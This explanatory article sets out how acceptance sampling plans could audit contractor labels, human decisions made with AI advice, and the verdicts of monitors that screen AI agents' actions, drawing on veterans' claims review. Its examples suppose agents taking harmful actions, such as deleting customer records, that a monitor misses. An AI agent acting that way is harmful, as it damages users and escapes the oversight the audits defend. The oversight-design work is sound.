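# Acceptance Sampling Plans for Auditing Human and AI Oversight Work

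## What acceptance sampling is and which oversight work it could audit

Acceptance sampling is the branch of industrial statistics used to decide from a random sample whether to accept or reject a whole batch. An inspector draws a fixed number of items, counts the defective ones, and accepts the batch if the count does not exceed a limit. Manufacturers have used the method since the 1920s and armies since the Second World War, and government statistical offices have applied it to clerical work.

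The same arithmetic could set audit rates for the work people and models do to train and oversee AI systems. Much of that work comes in large volumes of similar items: the labels contractors attach to training data, the decisions people make when shown an AI recommendation, and the verdicts of monitors, which are automated systems that screen an AI's actions or outputs and flag some of them. The *worker* is the person or model that produced the label, decision or verdict. The *checker* is the person or model that inspects a sampled item and judges whether it is an error.

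### More work than anyone can re-check

Consider an invented organisation, to which later examples return. Each week it handles:

- 20,000 labels from contractors;
- 5,000 human decisions made with an AI recommendation;
- 1,000,000 actions by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as editing files or sending messages), all of which pass through a monitor that flags 5,000.

The remaining 995,000 actions form the *unflagged stream*, everything the monitor screened and let through. Whatever the monitor missed is in there.

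Re-checking all of this at one minute per item would take about 17,000 hours a week, the full-time work of some 430 people. So organisations check only part of it, and they tend to decide how much by habit. A typical rule is "review 10%", which here would mean 2,000 labels, 500 decisions and 100,000 monitor verdicts a week, and nobody could say what those checks protect against. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) write in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that labelling projects often choose their sample sizes ad hoc and make them too small. According to ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size*, lawyers who use software to sort documents usually sample for 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2% to 5%, often without regard to their data.

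The sample should not be a fixed percentage of the batch, because the reliability of a random sample depends mostly on how many items it holds and much less on its share of the batch. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong. Ten percent of a batch of 200 is 20 labels, and there is a 34% chance that all 20 are correct. Ten percent of the full week's 20,000 is 2,000 labels, which will include about 100 errors, far more than are needed to reveal a problem. Tian Pan's July 2026 essay, *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, makes this argument with figures from the standard industrial tables, which specify 50 items from a lot of 500 but only 125 from a lot of 3,200. But Pan gets the conclusion backwards, writing that flat percentages over-inspect small batches and under-inspect large ones. By those same figures, a 10% rule takes the right number from the small lot and 320 items from the large one, more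 than twice the number specified.

Software development gives some idea of how little checking AI work can get. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) reports that one coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, produced over 400,000 pull requests (proposed code changes that other developers can review before they are accepted) in two months. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub and found no recorded review on 61% of them (20,621). AI agents were the only reviewers on another 23%, and a human visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

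The 61% is weaker evidence than it looks for Pan's claim that most teams improvise their reviewing, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment, as Duma and colleagues point out. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) covers a dataset in which a single developer read, fixed and merged 78.9% of the agents' pull requests. These projects also seem to have a habit of light recorded review, whether an agent or a person wrote the code. In repositories that had pull requests from both, 71% of the agents' and 65% of the humans' had a recorded review, and a human took part in about 30% of each.

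More seriously, none of these records contains an error rate, and reviewing the most conspicuous items does not supply one. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, trained a model to predict from a change's size and file types how much reviewing it would need. A team that looked at only the top 20% of the model's ranking would catch 69% of the most laborious pull requests. This helps maintainers plan their time, but a pull request that takes a lot of work to review is not necessarily wrong, and the error rate among the largest changes is not a reliable guide to the rate among small ones. Estimating the error rate across all changes requires a random sample.

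### From Bell Labs to ISO 2859

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed acceptance sampling at Bell Telephone Laboratories for equipment that the American telephone system made and bought in bulk. They published the method in 1929 in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*. According to *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941), the idea of protecting against accepting a single bad lot dates from 1924, and the idea of capping the average error rate of everything that leaves inspection dates from 1927. Their tables let an inspector look up how many pieces to draw and how many defects to allow in order to minimize total inspection.

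Many accounts start with the war instead. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the American standards agency NIST, uses the example of bullets. An army can't test every bullet, because none would be left to fire, but if it tests none, it may discover defects only in battle. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) recounts that Bell Laboratories staff were heavily involved in the wartime sampling plans, which later evolved into the American military standard MIL-STD-105D. According to *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted that standard with minor changes in 1974 as ISO 2859. The American military eventually withdrew its standard, and a civilian version, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, replaced it. In *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, Vandenbemden (2026) expects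 a revision of Z1.4 to follow the new ISO edition.

That edition came out in January 2026. Like its predecessors, it gives rules for accepting or rejecting lots in a series, and switching rules that tighten or relax inspection as the producer's record changes. The scope of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) extends beyond factories to include "data or records" and "administrative procedures". The standard assumes a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process, and a separate part, ISO 2859-2, covers isolated lots. The main standard therefore fits a contractor's weekly deliveries of labels well enough, but not a one-off dataset from an unknown vendor.

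### The sampling plan and its two risks

A *lot* is a batch of work items, such as 1,000 labels from one contractor, that the auditor accepts or rejects as a whole. A *sampling plan* (n, c) is an instruction to inspect n randomly chosen items from the lot and accept the lot if at most c of them are wrong. We call c the *acceptance number*.

To choose a plan, the auditor first sets two error rates. The *acceptable rate*, or AQL in the industrial literature, is the rate at or below which lots should nearly always pass. The *rejectable rate* (RQL, or LTPD in older texts) is the rate at or above which they should nearly always fail. Some wrong decisions are unavoidable because a random sample can have a higher or lower error rate than its lot. The *producer's risk*, alpha, is the probability of rejecting a lot whose error rate equals the acceptable rate. The *consumer's risk*, beta, is the probability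 of accepting a lot whose error rate equals the rejectable rate. In oversight work, the producer is the worker, who is harmed when good work is rejected, and the consumer is whoever relies on the labels, decisions or verdicts. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives 5% for alpha and 10% for beta as the usual values.

One of that chapter's examples applies directly to labels. For a lot of 1,000 labels, with an acceptable error rate of 1% and a rejectable rate of 5%, the plan (134, 3) keeps both risks within their customary limits. The checker inspects 134 labels and passes the lot if three or fewer are wrong. The chance of passing depends on how many errors the lot contains.

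| Errors among the 1,000 labels | True error rate | Chance that the lot passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 97% |
| 20 | 2% | 73% |
| 30 | 3% | 41% |
| 40 | 4% | 19% |
| 50 | 5% | 8% |

Alpha here is about 3% and beta about 8%. Plotting the last column against the true error rate gives the plan's *operating characteristic curve*, or OC curve. An ideal curve would drop vertically at some error rate, so that every lot with a lower rate passed and every lot with a higher rate failed, but only a complete and faultless inspection gives that. A sample gives a sloping curve, and the plan offers very little assurance about lots with error rates between the two chosen rates. A lot with 3% errors, for example, has slightly less than a 50% chance of passing.

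The rule "review 10%" has no such curve until somebody specifies how many errors in the sample would be too many. Setting that limit is the main change an organisation that audits by habit would have to make to use the classical method, and it comes before any mathematics.

### Judging, estimating and repairing

Suppose the checker finds exactly three errors among the 134 labels. The lot passes, but the sample is too small to estimate the contractor's error rate precisely. The rate in the sample is 2.2%, but at 95% confidence the lot could contain anywhere from 6 to 61 errors. An auditor who needs the rate itself, to compare two contractors or to publish the quality of a dataset, usually has to inspect considerably more labels. Klie and colleagues calculate that deciding only whether to accept or reject the lot can cut the sample by up to half.

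Dodge and Romig insisted that the inspector uses the number of defects to decide what to do next, not to estimate the lot's quality. In its 2026 edition, ISO describes acceptance more loosely, as resting implicitly on an estimate of the process's error rate, but in an ordinary plan the inspector still only compares a count with the acceptance number, c.

Sampling alone removes few of the errors in the work. If the 1,000 labels hold 20 errors, the checker will on average find two or three of them. Most such lots pass, and the other 17 or 18 errors go into use. Dodge and Romig accepted that a buyer who samples gives up the assurance that each piece is sound, and they thought sampling might not be suitable at all for characteristics of vital importance. Their inspectors removed errors in bulk only after a lot had failed, by checking everything that remained. In the running example, an audit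 of the unflagged stream could show that the monitor misses too much, but it could not be relied on to find the one action last Tuesday that deleted a customer's records.

### Who has proposed it for AI, and who has used it

Klie and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Apple, proposed acceptance sampling for data annotation in 2024. In their scheme, a project hands out labelling in batches and an expert inspects a sample of each. If a batch fails, it goes back for correction or the annotators are retrained. They tested the scheme by simulating audits of two public text datasets whose errors earlier researchers had counted, and left trials in real labelling projects to future work.

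Pan proposed the same for the output of AI agents two years later. A lot might be one week's pull requests from a single automated workflow. The acceptable fault rate would depend on the stakes, perhaps 4% for cosmetic faults in generated documentation and 0.1% for wrong refund decisions. If a lot failed, a human would review all of it. Pan reports no trial either, and says that almost nobody in AI engineering has adopted the method.

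Other recent proposals use random audits without an accept-or-reject rule. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking that an organisation's staff still understand the research its AI systems produce. If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits per quarter have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Since a single failure triggers closer scrutiny, this is in effect the plan (17, 0). It suits the proposal's aim of detecting a systematic loss of understanding, but it is little use for detecting rare failures, since at a failure rate of 1%, 17 audits would find none 84% of the time.

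*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) shows that auditing fewer decisions can leave humans with more cases to review. In its simulations, a fraud team may automate decisions only after random audits provide enough evidence that doing so is safe. On one dataset, humans reviewed 27.0% of all cases at a 5% audit rate, 23.2% at 10%, 29.5% at 20% and 37.6% at 30%. On two other datasets, low audit rates sent nearly all cases to human review because the audits provided too little evidence to allow automation.

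The documented field use is older, and none of it concerns modern AI. American statistical agencies were checking human coders' work in much the same way by the early 1980s, although Klie and colleagues believed that they were the first to study acceptance sampling for data annotation, which may be true of machine learning. Harris, in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, describes how the National Center for Health Statistics treated death records. A coder assigned medical codes to a batch of 2,500 to 3,000 records, other coders independently coded a sample of them, and if the first coder's error rate was too high, the whole batch was coded again. When staff cuts loomed, the centre shrank its plan from (900, 45) to (90, 7). According to Harris, this raised the chance that a batch with 10% errors would pass from virtually zero to 30%.

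Decisions that people make with a machine's advice also have a precedent. Most quality control plans for the US Census Bureau's economic surveys were acceptance sampling plans, and some clerks there classified businesses by industry by choosing from possible codes that a computer displayed. Cevis and Peregoy report in *An Overview of Quality Control Procedures in the Economic Area* that the Bureau had a sample of these cases worked again with the same programs.

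The nearest precedent for the monitor's unflagged stream comes from litigation. When software or a keyword search sorts documents for a lawsuit, the relevant documents it misses end up in the discarded pile, which lawyers call the null set. The fraction of the null set that is relevant is its *elusion*, and the opinion in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* explains that a random sample of the null set can be used to estimate it. The judge in that case made such a sample part of the search protocol in August 2018 (Hunton Andrews Kurth, *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, 2018). *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) has since treated certifying software-assisted reviews as a statistical quality control problem.

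It is hard to find published accounts of anyone using acceptance sampling on an AI monitor's verdicts or on decisions based on a current model's advice. An organisation starting now would have to measure its own error rates and its checkers' accuracy before it could trust a sampling plan built on them.

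## Defining the lot, the item and the error

Before an auditor can apply a plan such as (134, 3) to 1,000 labels, someone has to decide which labels belong together, what counts as one label, and what makes a label wrong. These decisions can change the result from pass to fail even if the work is the same, and a larger sample does not correct a bad decision.

### Which work belongs in one lot

The auditor passes or fails a lot as a whole, so each lot should contain work that one process produced under the same conditions. For oversight work, this usually means one worker, one type of task and one period. If the worker is a model, a new version or a new prompt should start a new lot, even partway through a period.

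Suppose a lot of 1,000 labels has 900 from contractor A, with 1% errors, and 100 from contractor B, with 10% errors. The lot contains 19 errors, a rate of 1.9%, and the (134, 3) plan passes it 76% of the time. Only about 13 of the 134 sampled labels are B's. If the auditor had waited for 1,000 labels from B and judged them as a separate lot, that lot would have passed about once in 4,000 tries. If each contractor had instead supplied 500 labels at the same error rates, the mixed lot would have 55 errors and fail 95% of the time, and A's good labels would be sent back with B's.

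*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) reports a case in which a high average hid poor results in some categories. A language model extracted facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which decides disability claims in 57 regional offices, had the same problem. It put its national accuracy at 89.5% in fiscal year 2013, but individual offices ranged from 78.4% to 96.8%, according to *Veterans' Disability Benefits* (2014), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The VA also undersampled claims that had moved from one office to another, and those claims had historically been less accurate. A labelling project could make the same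 mistake with tasks that one contractor starts and another finishes, so it has to assign every item to a lot that the checker samples from.

Narrow lots require more checks in total, because the sample shrinks much less than the lot does. If 20 contractors each deliver 1,000 of the week's 20,000 labels, auditing them separately with (134, 3) takes 2,680 checks, more than the old "review 10%" rule required. The organisation can instead let each contractor's lot fill over several weeks, but then it must either wait to use the labels or use them before the audit.

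*Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training AI safety filters, shows how much the choice of lot matters even when the rate of checking stays the same. Its project leads re-evaluated at least 15 of every 100 items. Fifteen checks are too few to judge a lot of 100, but the same rate gives 300 checks across a dataset of 2,000 prompts. That is enough to judge the dataset usefully, though not each annotator.

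### What counts as one item

A veteran's claim can list several medical conditions. If the VA decides one of five conditions wrongly, its work on that claim is 80% accurate when the item is a condition and 0% accurate when the item is a claim. The VA reported 96% accuracy by condition and 90% by claim for fiscal year 2013, according to testimony by GAO (2014). An auditor who allowed at most 5% errors would have accepted the work if the item was a condition and rejected it if the item was a claim.

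The gap can be wider for AI agents. If 1% of an agent's actions are wrong and each run has 50 actions, about 40% of runs contain at least one wrong action, assuming errors are independent. An acceptable error rate chosen for actions therefore can't be applied to runs, and the auditor has to choose a separate one.

When annotators mark spans of text, such as the names of people and companies, Klie and colleagues advise sampling at least whole sentences, because spans often depend on each other. An annotator who ends "University of Texas at Austin" after "Texas" and marks "Austin" as a separate place has made one mistake but produced two wrong spans. The plan's calculations would still hold if the checker drew each span separately from the whole lot. But a checker who opens a sentence will naturally judge all its spans, so a sample of 134 spans may come from only 40 sentences, with clustered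 errors. A list of spans also omits names the annotator failed to mark, so a checker who samples from it can't find those errors. For images, Klie and colleagues likewise prefer sampling whole images to sampling individual boxes drawn around objects.

A sensible item is the smallest piece of work that a checker can judge without looking at its neighbours. That may be a sentence for a name-tagging task and a conversation for a label such as "harassment", where the meaning depends on what came before. For an agent it is often the whole run, since deleting a backup and deleting the original can each look harmless alone. Larger items take longer to check, and the one minute budgeted per item is too short for a run of 50 actions.

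### Who decides that an item is wrong

The checker compares each item with a *reference answer*, which the audit treats as correct. The reference answer can come from an expert following written guidelines, from a panel, or from a later event such as a court ruling. Klie and colleagues point out that agreement among the workers is a poor substitute, because datasets with high agreement can still contain many errors.

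At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals against the VA's decisions, a panel decides whether to record an error. A majority of the reviewing attorneys and their chief have to agree, according to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). Reviewers also need some independence from the people they review. Until May 2002, some of the Board's judges both decided appeals and reviewed decisions for accuracy.

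Experts will disagree about some items however good the guidelines are. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) gives a hypothetical example from the Board in which a veteran dates a back injury to 1951 in one statement and 1953 in another. The judge finds that this damages the veteran's credibility, but the reviewer thinks the discrepancy is trivial. The Board told its reviewers not to record an error in such cases.

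That is fair to the judge, but it can determine whether the lot passes. If a sample of 134 labels contains two clear errors and four disputed ones, the lot passes the (134, 3) plan when disputed items don't count and fails when they do. The auditor should choose the rule before drawing the sample. One workable rule is to record "disputed" as a third verdict, leave it out of the count against the worker, and investigate when there are many, since the guidelines may be at fault. The VA's regional claims service had begun to log such cases by 2002, whereas the Board's reviewers only sent the judge a note.

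Large differences between workers deserve the same treatment. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) do not regard inconsistency as error in itself, but they think it can justify a closer look. In *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, they mention two judges in the same Social Security office, one of whom granted 89% of disability claims and the other 19%.

They also warn that a person can reach the right decision for the wrong reasons and then go wrong in other cases. This matters a great deal for decisions made with AI advice. Suppose the AI's recommendations are right 97% of the time. Someone who approves all of them unread will be wrong 3% of the time, which may be less often than a careful colleague who sometimes overrules the AI mistakenly. An audit of outcomes alone would then favour the person who read nothing. If the organisation employs people to catch the AI's mistakes, it should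 count an unread approval as an error even when the approval was right. The checker then needs evidence of the review, such as which documents the person opened and what reasons they gave.

### Separate limits for critical, major and minor errors

Industrial inspectors traditionally sort defects into three classes. A *critical* defect could endanger someone, a *major* one is likely to make the product fail or much less useful, and a *minor* one hardly affects its use. Each class has its own acceptance number, and the lot has to pass on all of them. For 1,000 labels on potentially dangerous chatbot requests, the limits might look like this:

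| Class | Example | Plan | Chance that the lot passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Request for help with a weapon labelled "safe" | (134, 0) | 87% with one such error, 24% with ten |
| Major | Harmful request put in the wrong category | (134, 3) | 97% at a 1% error rate, 8% at 5% |
| Minor | Missing language tag | (134, 10) | 99% at a 4% error rate, 5% at 12% |

The checker can use one sample for all three classes, but the top row shows that 134 labels give little protection against a rare critical error. Critical errors need a much larger sample or another method.

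Counting all errors together gives a figure that is hard to interpret. In 2001 the Board of Veterans' Appeals failed a decision for any deficiency, including grammar and spelling, and reported 87% accuracy. When GAO asked it to leave out formatting errors, the figure rose to 92%. The Board then took GAO's advice and stopped counting errors that would not lead a court to overturn a decision or send it back. It could have kept both counts and published them separately. Its reviewers now distinguish customer service errors, procedural errors and "clear and unmistakable" errors, but the published accuracy rate still combines them.

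### Labels, decisions and monitor verdicts

For the invented organisation, the choices might come out as follows.

| Stream | Lot | Item | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | One contractor, one task, one week | Sentence, image or conversation | Label that the expert rejects under the guidelines |
| Decisions made with AI advice | One person, one case type, one or more months | Case | Wrong outcome or, counted separately, inadequate review |
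| Flagged actions | One monitor version, one week | Flagged action, with its context | False alarm |
| Unflagged stream | One monitor version, one week | Agent run, or an action with its context | Miss |

The monitor has two rows because its false alarms are all among the 5,000 flagged actions and its misses are all among the 995,000 others. Suppose 1,000 of the week's actions were harmful and the monitor flagged half of them. It then raised 4,500 false alarms and missed 500 harmful actions, so 0.5% of its million verdicts were wrong. A sample of 134 from all the verdicts would pass (134, 3) more than 99% of the time, even though the monitor missed half of the harmful actions. A monitor that never flagged anything would have an even lower error rate, 0.1%.

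*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) applies this separation to a search for research papers. The author found that 99 of 100 papers sampled from the final collection belonged there, and that none of 200 sampled from the largest rejected pool did. The second result does not rule out a large number of wrongly rejected papers. The pool held 980,323 records, and if about 14,600 of them had been wrongly rejected, a sample of 200 would still have a 5% chance of including none of them. That number is nearly as large as the collection itself, which held 14,767 papers.

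### Random review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board also provides unusually good evidence on whether random audits improve human decisions. Veterans who lose there can appeal to an independent court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, so researchers could compare the reviewers' verdicts with the court's.

For nearly 15 years, a team of attorneys reviewed 5% to 10% of the judges' draft decisions. According to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2005), the team took every 20th original decision and every 10th decision in a case that the court had sent back. From fiscal year 2002, it counted only errors that could be expected to make the court reverse or return a decision. When the team found one, it wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

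By this standard the Board was 93% accurate in fiscal year 2004. The court reversed or sent back the Board's decision, at least in part, in 88% of the 3,489 appeals it decided on their merits in 2003 and 2004. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because veterans appeal only some decisions and tend to choose those they can win. The court reversed or sent back about 1,500 decisions a year, or 4% of the 38,400 that the Board made in 2004, so a 7% error rate could account for all of them.

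When veterans appealed decisions that the review team had pronounced free of error, the court returned nearly three-quarters of them, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019). Daniel Ho and David Marcus add in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the team identified defective reasoning in the same decisions at one-sixth of the court's rate. The team was supposed to predict the court's response, but it was far more lenient than the court.

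Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, tested whether the reviews helped. Cases were selected at random, so reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have differed only in whether they were reviewed. Using records of nearly 600,000 cases, they found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals, and their estimates were precise. They attribute this to the programme's design. The Board used the same reviews to correct errors and to calculate its accuracy rate, so every error that a reviewer recorded lowered the rate. The lenient standard also limited the possible benefit, since reviewers who fault 7% of drafts can improve at most 7% of them.

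This is strong evidence against relying on a lenient sample review to repair decisions, but weaker evidence about acceptance sampling, because the Board never rejected a batch. The comparison also could not detect a deterrent effect, because if the prospect of review made judges more careful with every draft, reviewed and unreviewed decisions would have improved similarly.

Much of the gap between the Board and the court depends on whether a badly reasoned decision counts as an error. The Board told GAO in 2002 that the court had replaced the Board's outcome with its own in only about 1.6% of cases. In more recent data, about three-quarters of the court's reasons for returning cases concerned inadequate explanations. An auditor who counted only wrong outcomes could therefore call the Board accurate even though veterans whose cases were returned would have to wait for new decisions.

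The pattern has persisted. The reviewers now record only errors they consider "undebatable". In fiscal year 2022 they found such errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts from the Board's newer appeals process, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. From 2019 to 2022 the court returned over 80% of appealed cases at least in part. Judges may ignore the reviewers' corrections, and GAO found that the Board does not track whether judges make them.

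Ho, Marcus and Ray suggest a test that other auditors could use on their own error standards. The test compares what later happens to items that checkers passed with what happens to items that nobody checked. For decisions made with AI advice, auditors might compare the number of complaints that the organisation upholds. If checked decisions lead to as many upheld complaints as unchecked ones, the checkers' standard may be too lenient.

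## Choosing the sample size and the acceptance number

After defining a lot, an item and an error, the auditor chooses the sample size n and the acceptance number c using four numbers: the acceptable error rate, the rejectable error rate, and the risk of a wrong decision the auditor will tolerate at each. The usual goal, as Grubbs (1949) stated it in *On Designing Single Sampling Inspection Plans*, is to find the smallest sample with which, say, 95% of lots at the acceptable rate pass and 90% of lots at the rejectable rate fail. Grubbs supplied printed tables of these plans, and free software now finds them in seconds.

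### The probability that a lot passes

Suppose a lot holds N items, D of them wrong, and the checker inspects n items at random without inspecting any item twice. The number of errors in the sample then follows the *hypergeometric distribution*, and the probability that the lot passes is

P(pass) = sum over k = 0, 1, …, c of C(D, k) × C(N − D, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts every sample the checker could draw. The numerator counts the samples with exactly k errors, and adding up the terms from k = 0 to k = c covers every sample that lets the lot pass. If a lot of 20 labels contains two errors and the checker inspects five labels and allows no errors, only one term remains: C(18, 5) / C(20, 5) = 8,568 / 15,504, or 55%.

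The *binomial distribution* gives a simpler formula, without the lot size:

P(pass) = sum over k = 0, 1, …, c of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here p is the probability that any one item is wrong.

The hypergeometric formula is for judging one finite lot, which SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans* calls Type A sampling. The binomial formula is for judging the process that produces the lots, and *Attribute Sampling Plans* uses it for a continuing stream from one supplier. An auditor needs the hypergeometric formula to decide whether to release 1,000 labels, and the binomial formula to decide whether to keep using the model that produced them.

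For large lots, the choice between the binomial and hypergeometric distributions hardly matters, because removing a few items barely changes the proportion of errors among the rest. In an example from the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, with a sample of 20 and no errors allowed, a lot with 5% errors passes 35.5% of the time if it holds 1,000 items and 35.8% if it is infinitely large. Klie and colleagues recommend the binomial only when the lot is at least ten times the size of the sample. In smaller lots, the binomial often requires checking more items than necessary.

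### Searching for the smallest plan

If c stays the same, a larger sample catches more bad lots but also fails more good ones, since every extra item is another chance to find an error. Raising c has the opposite effect. The auditor therefore has to adjust n and c together, and the standard search, which Klie and colleagues also use, goes through the values of c in order:

1. Start with c = 0.
2. Find the largest n at which a lot at the acceptable rate still passes with probability 1 − alpha or more.
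3. Find the smallest n at which a lot at the rejectable rate passes with probability beta or less.
4. If the n from step 3 is no larger than the n from step 2, stop and use it. Otherwise raise c by one and repeat steps 2 and 3.

With an acceptable rate of 1%, a rejectable rate of 5%, alpha at 5% and beta at 10%, the binomial formula gives these results:

| c | Largest n that protects good lots | Smallest n that catches bad lots |
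|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 1 | 35 | 77 |
| 2 | 82 | 105 |
| 3 | 137 | 132 |

If the auditor allows no errors, catching bad lots reliably takes 45 checks, but any sample larger than five rejects more than 5% of good lots. The smallest acceptance number c that meets both conditions is 3, which works with any sample size n from 132 to 137. The smallest plan (n, c) is (132, 3). Its risks are 4.4% for alpha and 9.9% for beta, slightly below the limits because n and c must be whole numbers.

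| True error rate | Chance that the lot passes under (132, 3) |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 95.6% |
| 2% | 72.8% |
| 3% | 43.8% |
| 4% | 22.2% |
| 5% | 9.9% |
| 6% | 4.0% |

The (134, 3) plan used for the 1,000 labels in earlier examples falls in the same range. The hypergeometric formula shows that (128, 3) would be enough for a lot of exactly 1,000, so an organisation using (134, 3) checks six more labels per lot than its targets require.

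The sample size depends most on how close the acceptable and rejectable error rates are. If the auditor lowers the rejectable rate from 5% to 3% and changes nothing else, the smallest sample rises from 132 to about 390. At 2%, it exceeds 1,200. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a similar example for a lot of 500, with an acceptable rate of 5% and a consumer's risk of 20%. Lowering the rejectable rate from 15% to 8% raises the sample from 51 items to 226, almost half the lot. An auditor who can make only 130 checks per lot can't reliably tell a 1% error rate from a 2% one, however the plan is designed.

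Changing the risks has a smaller effect. *AccSamplingDesign* (Truong, Miranda and Kissling, 2026), a paper on free software that runs this search, uses the same error rates of 1% and 5% but sets alpha at 2% and beta at 15%. The resulting plan, (144, 4), needs 12 more checks than (132, 3) even though it allows a higher risk of accepting bad lots, because it cuts the actual risk of rejecting good work from 4.4% to 1.5%. An organisation that returns rejected lots without paying for them might consider the extra checks worthwhile.

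### Ten percent of 200 and ten percent of 5,000

The same search shows that the rule "review 10%" fits both small and large lots poorly. For targets of 1% and 5%, with alpha at 5% and beta at 10%, the hypergeometric formula gives the following plans.

| Items in the lot | Sample under a 10% rule | Smallest plan that meets both risks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | (89, 2) |
| 1,000 | 100 | (128, 3) |
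| 5,000 | 500 | (131, 3) |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | (132, 3) |

For a lot of 200, the 10% rule gives a sample of 20, which is too small whatever the acceptance number. If the plan allows no errors in the sample (c = 0), a lot at the acceptable rate (two errors) fails 19% of the time, and a lot at the rejectable rate (ten errors) passes 34% of the time. If the plan allows one error, a lot at the acceptable rate almost always passes, but a lot at the rejectable rate passes 74% of the time.

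For a lot of 5,000, the rule requires 500 checks. With c = 12, both risks fall below half a percent, which is far more protection than the auditor asked for. The organisation could use the 369 unnecessary checks to audit almost three more lots of the same size.

Meeting both risk limits for a lot of 200 requires checking 45% of it, which is another reason to let a small contractor's lot fill over several weeks.

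*Statistical Quality Control* says that before modern sampling systems, industry commonly inspected a fixed percentage of each lot, often with an acceptance number of zero. It gives the example of a producer whose goods are 4% defective and an inspector who checks 10% of each lot and allows no defects. Lots of 50 pass 81% of the time, lots of 100 pass 65% of the time, lots of 200 pass 42% of the time, and lots of 1,000 pass less than 2% of the time. The producer therefore has a strong motive to deliver in lots of 50. A labelling contractor who can choose the batch size has the same motive to submit small batches, because they pass more often even if the labels are the same.

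### How likely an accepted lot is to be bad

A consumer's risk of 10% means that a lot at the rejectable rate has a 10% chance of passing. This is easily confused with the chance that a passed lot is bad, which depends on how many incoming lots are bad. The sampling plan does not affect that number.

The share of accepted lots that are bad depends on how many of the submitted lots are bad, even when the plan and its consumer's risk stay the same. Suppose 1,000 lots go through the (132, 3) plan, of which 100 are bad, with 5% errors, and 900 are good, with 1%. About 10 bad lots and 860 good ones pass, so roughly 1% of the accepted lots are bad. If 500 lots are bad, about 50 bad lots and 478 good ones pass, and the share rises to 9%. If 900 are bad, the share is 48%.

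The producer's risk can be misread in the same way. When 100 of the 1,000 lots are bad, about 90 bad lots and 40 good ones fail. Nearly a third of the rejected lots are therefore good, even though alpha is only 4.4%. A manager who treats every rejection as proof of bad work will often be unfair to a mostly reliable workforce.

Klie and colleagues make this kind of mistake when they write that an accepted batch's hidden error rate is below the acceptable rate "with a chance of β". If beta is 10%, that would mean an accepted batch has only a 10% chance of being good. Their formulas use beta correctly, so the mistake does not affect their sample sizes, but a reader who relied on the sentence would misinterpret audit results.

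To calculate the chance that an accepted lot is bad, the auditor must estimate before sampling how common each error rate is. This estimate is called a *prior*, and past audits of the same worker are the obvious source for it. Sorting lots into 1% and 5% also oversimplifies, because many real lots will fall in between. If a third of lots had 1% errors, a third 3% and a third 5%, 36% of the accepted lots would exceed the acceptable rate, and most of those would have 3% errors.

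Without past audits, the answer depends heavily on the prior the auditor chooses. In *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive*, Bernburg and Klauenberg (2025) examined plans from ISO 2859-2, which covers isolated lots, using a prior under which every possible number of errors is equally likely. Because the tests they studied destroy the sampled items, they assessed the quality of the remaining items. For a lot of 90 and the plan (50, 0), they found a 44% chance that at least 2% of the remaining 40 items (at least one item) were faulty. The standard aims for a consumer's risk of about 10%. By the hypergeometric formula, a lot of 90 with two faulty items would pass 19% of the time.

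The uninspected remainder matters for labels too, even though checking a label does not destroy it. If the checker corrects the errors in the sample, all the errors left in an accepted lot are among the items nobody inspected. However, the 44% should not be applied to ordinary labelling. Under the equal prior, a lot with 90 errors is as likely as a lot with none, which is far too pessimistic for a contractor with a decent record. Bernburg and Klauenberg allow the consumer to use a more informative prior.

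When all lots have the same underlying quality, an auditor learns nothing about the rest of a lot from a sample that passes. *Statistical Quality Control* gives the example of a steady process that makes 4% defective items, with defects scattered at random, and an inspector who checks 5 items from each lot of 50 and allows no defects. The inspector rejects 18.5% of the lots, and the accepted lots are 3.6% defective. The improvement comes entirely from the five items in each accepted lot that the inspector found to be sound. The other 45 are on average as defective as the uninspected items in the rejected lots. Sampling can separate good lots from bad ones only if their underlying quality differs, as it may between contractors or between the old and new versions of a model.

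### Deciding compared with estimating

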